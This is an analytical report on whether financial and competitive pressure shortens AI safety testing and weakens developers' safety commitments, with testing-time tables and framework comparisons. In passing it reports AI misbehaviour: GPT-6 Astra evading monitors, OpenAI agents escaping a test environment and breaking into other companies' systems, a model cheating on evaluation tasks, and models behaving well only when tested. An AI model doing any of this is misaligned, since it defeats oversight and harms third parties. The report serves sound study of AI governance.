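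The companies that narrowly met their forecasts also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts to optional spending. This is consistent with some managers sacrificing safety to reach the target. The link to injuries is still only an association, because nobody randomly assigned targets to companies. Companies that narrowly meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries, such as having a sudden rush of orders.

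For a listed AI developer, the equivalent would be cutting a testing budget, or launching a model in the last week of a quarter, to meet a sales forecast. Founders' voting control might not prevent this, since managers may want to meet the forecast for the sake of their pay or reputation.

Analysts can also have a good influence on safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. These companies spent more on safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's pay contract. Their managers were also more likely to discuss it when presenting results to investors.

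The two findings are compatible. A forecast creates pressure to reach a particular number, while analysts who ask about safety make neglect of it easier to notice. The effect of a listing on an AI developer may therefore depend on whether analysts learn to ask how long the company tested a model as well as how many customers it gained. Factory injuries are easier to ask about than model testing because a company can report a yearly total.

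### Deadlines and drug safety

Drug regulation shows what can happen when reviewers face deadlines. Under a programme that drug makers help to fund, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines to deadlines, which Congress later set at 10 months for standard applications and 6 months for priority ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker looked for the effects of these deadlines in approvals between 1950 and 2004.

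The trade publication MM+M reports their main result, that 14% of the 97 drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs. These percentages represent only about 20 problem drugs, so a few errors in the data would matter. If five of the problem drugs in the late group belonged in the other group, the late group's risk would be about twice the other group's instead of nearly five times. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the analysis and was preparing a rebuttal.

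Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) reexamined the question and also found that approvals piled up before deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline had higher rates of withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. But reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, so the drugs still waiting near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. The bunching shows that deadlines change when reviewers decide, but it does not by itself show that haste caused the later problems.

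Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.64% of all approvals, more than twice the share it would have if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines, which are not set by law, had more harmful side effects, including deaths. The link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

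The researchers could not explain the surges with official quotas, financial incentives or the end of a budget year. They think regulators were trying to finish a certain amount of work before a calendar period ended. If so, a developer might rush to launch before a conference or the end of a quarter even if no investor had asked it to.

These studies are most relevant to government testing of AI models before release. Officials who get up to 30 days with a model under the June 2026 order may also make hurried judgements near the end of that period. An FDA reviewer who needs another month can hold a drug back, because the company can't sell it without approval. Under the voluntary AI process, however, a developer can release its model after the 30 days even if officials haven't finished. Officials who wanted more time would have to persuade the company to wait or use a separate power such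 as export controls.

A payment that depended on a launch date would put similar pressure on a developer's own testers, unlike SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI's restructuring.

### Repairs after release

A developer can change a closed model after launch, and can often add a filter within days, which makes early release less damaging than in most of these industries. A factory can't undo an injury. Hill and Stein found that later deposits of protein structures closed about 75% of the quality gap that competition had created, but most of these improvements required a new experiment at a cost of around $120,000.

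Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm occurs before the repair. Suppose customers have 100 million conversations a day with a new model, and one in a million causes serious harm because of a hidden fault. If the developer takes five days to find and fix the fault, 500 conversations will have caused serious harm. A rare fault that lets someone plan a deadly attack could do all its damage through a single conversation.

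Repairs such as filters can also block a known type of dangerous request, but they can't reliably correct a model that has learned to behave well only when it detects a test. The evidence from drugs and factories is therefore most relevant to open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, and to severe harms that happen quickly.

### Harm to people outside the company

In the injury studies, injuries rose when companies were short of money, even though the companies paid for some of the damage themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very tentatively, that each injury cost a company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost production and other expenses.

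An AI developer may bear a smaller share of the harm its models cause than a factory owner bears of the harm a factory causes. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and they may never find out which model the criminal used. A developer under financial pressure would therefore lose less by cutting safety than a factory owner would, and might cut it further. Regulation and publicity can reverse this, as when the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 cost Anthropic sales.

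Players in the simulated race risked only their own winnings, not harm to others. Some people who would gamble with their own £2 might be more careful if a setback also cost a stranger money, while others might take more risks if the stranger bore the whole loss. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied only private risk, although many of the harms people fear from advanced AI would fall on the public.

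## Measured release timing and testing time

AI developers seldom publish how long they tested a model. Most of the available dates come from outside evaluators and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish on their models. These dates show that since late 2024, evaluators have usually had between a few days and four weeks to test a major model. They do not show a steady decline in testing time, and nobody who supplied them has attributed a short testing window to an investor, a compute contract or a government customer.

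### Dates for major releases

The blogger miclchen collected access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table below adds later dates from OpenAI and from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. The other evaluators are METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A dash marks information missing from the public record.

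| Model | Evaluators' first access | Testing time | Release | Developer's safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | Six months, according to press reports | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | About 10 weeks before launch | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 (METR) | 6 days | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 7 days (METR) | February 2025 | Same day |
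| o3 | – | 15 days to three weeks (METR) | April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 (METR) | Three weeks | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 (SecureBio) | 8 days | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 3 September 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October 2026 (SecureBio) | 18 days | 17 November 2026 | Same day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | About a week (METR) | February 2025 | Same day |
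| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 (UK AISI) | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 (UK AISI) | 8 days | 24 November 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 (Apollo Research) | 3 working days (UK AISI) | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 | 2024 |
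| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | March 2025 | April 2025 |

Different evaluators do different work, so it is safer to compare testing times from the same evaluator. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days on o1-preview in September 2024 to three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, during a year in which OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion. SecureBio's rose from 8 days with GPT-5.5 to 18 with GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. These are only a few cases, but they don't fit a simple account in which more outside money always means shorter tests.

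Most of these testing windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most serious risks and testing methods. Among models released since late 2024 with full dates for first access and release, only GPT-5 met that minimum, with METR receiving access four weeks before launch.

The largest gap in the table is for Google. miclchen found a testing time for only one Google model, and none of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* covers a Gemini model. Google has relied less on outside money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so its testing times would be the natural comparison for theirs.

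### One week for GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the first major use of its new procedure for checking whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. Three people familiar with the tests told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressured to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished in one week.

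A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post he thought a week had been enough, though he accepted that the timing was "squeezed". He had noticed the problem in April and agreed with senior managers that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

The team also rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The tight deadline here cut testing time but may have raised spending on the tests. Even with rehearsal, the team had to warn the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to think about the results.

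OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had held back some audio and image features for more safety work. It also promised to allow more time in future.

OpenAI reports that outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, including about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. The ten weeks and the single week can both be correct, because the longer period covers broad searches for faults in successive versions, while the week covers the tests for catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore report a long testing period even if it rushed the most important tests.

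The case is good evidence that a launch date shortened safety tests, because even the company's representative accepted that the work was compressed. It is much weaker evidence about why the leaders chose that date. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference, so a rival's announcement may have been the reason, but nobody the Post quoted said so or mentioned investors, compute or a government customer.

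### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), these people said testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, but had "just days" with newer models.

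The two-month delay is the most useful detail in the report because testers would have missed those abilities if they had stopped after a week. But GPT-4's testers were working out how to test such a model for the first time, and later teams could reuse what they learned.

Some testers expected to have less than a week with o3 before its release. METR said its work on o3 and a smaller model took three weeks, and OpenAI's system card gives 15 days. These accounts can all be true if OpenAI gave some testers access much later than others. A single figure for a model's testing window can therefore be misleading even when the source is reliable.

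Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had sped up the work. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that testing now took less time.

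Some testers also complained that OpenAI had tested less advanced versions of its models than the ones it released. Automating tests to make them faster would not solve that problem, because the released version might behave differently from the one tested.

This time the sources gave competition as the reason. In news summaries, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* listed Google, Meta and xAI as rivals, while TechBriefly listed DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models. Investors may have made OpenAI more sensitive to these rivals, but the summaries do not report any source saying so.

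### Late and missing safety reports

A developer can test a model before launch without giving outsiders enough information to judge the tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) 87 days after the model's launch. Google took about three weeks to publish safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

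OpenAI has since been quicker to publish safety documents for its largest models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) came out the same day as GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with that model in November. In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to.

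Outside evaluators often publish their findings after a model's release. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release but published its findings 15 days after the release. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's. A late public report is poor evidence that the tests were late, but customers and critics cannot object to the results until the model is already on sale.

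There is no evidence that finance caused any of these delays. Writing up results takes staff time, so a company in a hurry may finish the product before the report. A company may also prefer people to read about a model's faults after the launch publicity. No developer has published the internal discussions that would help to decide between these explanations.

### Short of time and compute in July 2026

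Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with models instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also described a shortage of computing capacity. Larger tests need more compute, and several evaluators often had to share one connection to a model, with a usage limit.

A limit of this kind can matter as much as the number of days. If a test needs 10,000 runs and the shared connection allows 1,000 a day, one evaluator could complete 70% of the test in seven days, but two evaluators sharing the allowance equally could complete only 35% each. The developer could let both reach 70% without delaying the launch by doubling the daily allowance.

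The report links the lack of time to companies racing to bring models to market. It does not connect the usage limits to the developers' long-term compute contracts. A developer might limit testers because it has too few chips, puts paying customers first or has not reconsidered the limit.

Money also affects the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, a large sum for a small evaluator but a trivial one for a frontier developer.

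Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced several of these problems to testing being voluntary. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, so they have to "stay on their good side". An evaluator that demanded four more weeks might get no access to the next model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer tests also occupy the developers' employees who supervise them, and may interfere with release schedules.

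More testing time alone would not have let METR (2026) reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR also needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. With the cheating attempts left out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

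METR did not report when its access to GPT-5.6 Sol began. It disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, although OpenAI's review did not change any conclusions. If a developer can block such conclusions, the public may not learn what testers found, even if they had ample time.

### The fortnight in June 2026

Within about two weeks early that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each warned about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). Both also offered developers free use of some tools.

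The timing is weak evidence that the listings sped up the releases. A company about to sell shares would like to show investors a leading model, but a confidential filing begins a long process before any public sale, so neither company needed to launch that fortnight to impress buyers. Anthropic did not sell shares until November, so it could have released its new model in August and still had results to show by then. Stan cites no document or insider attributing the June launches to the filings.

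A company that sincerely warned of the risks would not necessarily have launched later. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That summer, employees of several developers signed a petition for coordinated pacing and gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could do it alone.

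### Claude Mythos and other restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic held the model back and gave a preview to about a dozen founding partners and some 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it extended the programme to about 150 organisations.

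Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites this case in a formal model of staged release. It starts from the fact that defenders usually need longer than attackers. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to write code to exploit it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and wait for people to install it.

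Suppose attackers need 20 days with a new model to prepare an attack, and defenders need 45 to put a repair in place. If both get the model on the same day, attackers can do damage for 25 days before the repair is ready. If defenders get it 30 days earlier, they finish five days before attackers do. Delaying the release to everyone by 30 days would not by itself reduce the 25-day gap.

Landolt and colleagues model a developer that chooses how long a head start to give defenders by weighing the benefit to them against the income it loses by waiting. A developer under more financial pressure would therefore choose a shorter head start. Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is best for both the developer and the defenders across a range of assumptions. However, they got their estimates of what each side could do from a panel of AI models, and they assume that the developer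 values the defenders' welfare.

The restriction may have cost Anthropic between $350 million and $2 billion in profit, though no one outside the company knows the actual figure. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this line that the general public could use, 63 days after the April announcement. At its second-quarter rate, the company took in about $8 billion in revenue in that time. This rough estimate assumes that a general release would have added 10% to 30% to that revenue, and that Anthropic would have kept between 44% and 85% of the addition as profit.

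The true cost was probably towards the low end. Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so it would have struggled to serve a demanding new model to everyone. The restriction also drew much attention to the model's abilities. Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May, while the public still could not use Mythos. They evidently did not consider the delay a serious problem, and may even have seen it as a sign of a technical lead.

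Anthropic said it restricted the release for security reasons. The chip shortage may have made that decision easier, but it doesn't explain why the first users were organisations that maintain and defend important software.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September was much shorter. The model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch to a limited set of organisations, with wider access "over the coming days". A delay of a few days is a small burden on the developer, but it also gives defenders little time to repair anything. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI was by then releasing models more slowly than its rivals, which would have made a longer wait harder to accept.

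OpenAI had also interrupted its work in July, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. He did not say how much the pause cost, and the Axios account does not give its length. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six weeks after disclosing the breach. The company was evidently able to interrupt some work despite its obligations to suppliers, although the pause may have been brief.

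### Better tools and smaller steps

A shorter window can reflect better testing tools. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on a Monday and reported preliminary findings that Friday, using tests it had largely developed for earlier models. It had found that, with OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests.

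A week later, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had done so throughout, so ordinary users might have been safe without the repair, but it meant the model itself could refuse if the filters failed. Less than three weeks of testing was enough for the evaluator to find the fault and for OpenAI to correct it.

Testing this quickly depends on having a suitable test ready. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the two weeks before its launch but declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer to develop the right experiments. A short window is most harmful when a model behaves in a new way, because that is when evaluators most need time to design a test.

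How much testing a model needs also depends on how far it advances on the previous one. SecureBio compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and found mixed results rather than a large jump in biological ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough to evaluate a minor update, while a major advance may justify giving evaluators access to the model's internal workings.

If one developer tests a single model for 24 weeks in a year and another tests six models for three weeks each, the second tests each model for almost 90% less time. But its yearly total of 18 weeks is only a quarter lower, and its later tests can build on the earlier ones. Smaller steps between models carry a risk, though, if testers compare each model only with the one before and overlook how much has changed since the last thorough examination.

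### Continuous testing and risks before release

The testing window may soon stop being a useful measure at some companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who follow a model through its development could already understand it well when training ends. If the company released the model three days later, the dates would suggest a rushed launch even though evaluators might have studied the model for months.

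OpenAI has begun something similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this agreement and three others like it, but judged that they fell short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

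The case for continuous testing rests on when tests happen, as well as how long they last. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, not after a public launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught it. Doubling the final testing period would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

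In January 2025, METR recommended that developers test models before widespread internal use and try to forecast what their next model will be able to do. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed waiting period before internal use. A developer would register each new version with an auditor, then use it only for safety tests for a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually as many as 90. Training could continue in the meantime. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a repaired model was needed to stop a harmful one.

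Such a wait would be easier to check than a promise to test thoroughly, because the auditor would know when it began. It would also affect a developer's finances differently from a delayed launch. The company could keep selling its existing models, but its researchers would have to work without the new one. For a developer that relies on AI to build its next model, slower research could matter more than a few weeks of lost sales.

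## Measured safety spending and changes to safety commitments

None of the large developers publishes a yearly safety budget. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment research, but people who knew the team doing that work say it never received close to that much. Written commitments are easier to track than spending because companies publish each revision. Since 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

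### What developers disclose

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around its filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams but not their sizes, Google DeepMind gave no number, and the other four developers did not return the survey.

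Anthropic mentions its commitment to AI safety on the cover of its S-1, but journalists and analysts have reported no figure for safety spending from the filing. They have reported a research computing bill of up to $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The public figures are consistent with safety receiving 5% of that, the share Gan assumed in the race model, or 20%, which would be up to about $485 million or $1.9 billion respectively. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not how much went to safety.

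The largest recent pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to technical work on "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. The $1 billion covers more than AI safety, and the safety part is meant to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. It does not fund the OpenAI staff who test models before release.

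### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort.

OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the next four years, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of what the company used.

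OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything near the promised amount. It got a far smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of these people said nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant an equal amount each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

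OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In the summer of 2024 it told US senators that it was still keeping the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because in it OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected many other teams to contribute. If OpenAI counts their work and leaves most of the spending until near the deadline, it could still meet the literal promise by July 2027. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI has not published the starting amount or a running total.

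There is good evidence that the team was short of compute. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The evidence about the cause is weaker. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had always been short of compute. Investors pressed for Altman's return, so they may have contributed indirectly to the team losing its strongest advocate. None of Kahn's sources said an investor had asked OpenAI to give the team fewer chips.

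### When spending triples and its share halves

Even if developers published both the amount and the share of their safety spending, the number of models they release would matter too. Suppose that the hypothetical developer Alder grows as follows:

| | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Safety spending | $100 million | $300 million |
| Safety as a share of the total | 10% | 5% |
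| Models released | 2 | 8 |
| Safety spending per model | $50 million | $37.5 million |

Total safety spending matters most for research that Alder can reuse. Developing a better way to detect whether a model recognises a test costs the same whether Alder uses it on two models or eight. Spending per model is a better guide to how much testing each model gets before release. Safety's share of spending best shows whether safety research is keeping up with capability research. If Alder spends most of the other $5.7 billion on making models more capable, its safety staff will have three times the money but will have to understand systems that are changing much faster.

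### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023 and defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

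Anthropic replaced this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever happens from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow the stricter measures too but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The remaining commitment to delay depends on competitors. An appendix describes three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

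- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
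- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to wait in what may be the most likely case, where it is roughly level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but every company has that freedom. The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains the appendix on competitors.

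Version 3.0 also specifies who decides whether to release a risky model, which Anthropic's prospectus left unclear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for releasing it relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. The officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy sets no minimum for money, staff or compute.

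Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly. Since April the trust has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and reports its progress toward them.

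Earlier revisions also show that companies can loosen rules for different reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its full evaluations from three months to six. It had missed the old deadline by three days and found that the short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, just before activating its protections against model theft, it narrowed the requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but it still reduced the promised protection.

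### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals do. Its framework ordinarily requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a "High" model and, as METR quotes it, while OpenAI develops a "Critical" one.

The April 2025 version of the framework added an exception allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

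| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Follow its own plan and recommend stricter measures to the industry | No release of a "High" model until safeguards are sufficient |
| A rival is less careful | The commitment still applies, by Anthropic's later account | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
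| All close rivals are careful | No special rule | Delay until it matches them | No special rule |
| What it must tell the public | Changes to the policy | How far its reasoning relied on rivals' risks | Any lowering of its safeguards |

OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its standards, but that limit could still depend on its least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 41%. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent that drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

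OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). SoftBank had made part of its investment depend on that restructuring, so the change of wording is more closely connected to finance than either framework is. But the restructuring also confirmed the safety committee's power to stop a release, which matters more in practice. The *Sept 2026 update* (Not For Private Gain, 2026), from a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had used its authority to delay releases.

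### The reasons the companies gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft by governments was "currently not possible".

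In the policy, Anthropic describes competition as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

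Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's exception cites investors, debts or compute contracts as a reason. Anthropic comes closest when it admits that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also reported that it had introduced its current safeguards at "reasonable costs", so it did not present the change as a way to save money. But a company would be unlikely to announce that investors had asked it to drop a safety promise, so the companies' silence is only weak evidence that investors did not ask.

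Anthropic cited the government's failure to regulate among its reasons, but not the government's role as a customer. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful military uses of its models, but his demand probably did not prompt the rewrite. It concerned permitted uses, which Anthropic governs with a different policy, and a rewrite of that length had probably been under way for weeks.

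The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Both are funded by profitable businesses, so companies evidently can retreat from such promises even when they don't depend on investors. Competition fits the pattern better because it affects all four companies, though investors could still have made Anthropic or OpenAI more sensitive to it.

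Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is reasonable but not decisive. In Gan's race model, a catastrophe became less likely even when only one developer slowed down. But all developers in the model are equally careful, and Anthropic's concern is that the most careful one would fall behind. Anthropic also conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for it.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some now expect it to make some safety efforts, but none that would interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic would answer that it changed the promise openly, before it was required to pause. The change still reduces the value of similar promises, because a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment to pause shortly before it becomes expensive.

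### What the AI Safety Index found

The newest independent comparison is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Staff used public documents and the survey to collect evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged them within each area and averaged the area scores.

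| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |

Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and the French developer Mistral 0.33. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

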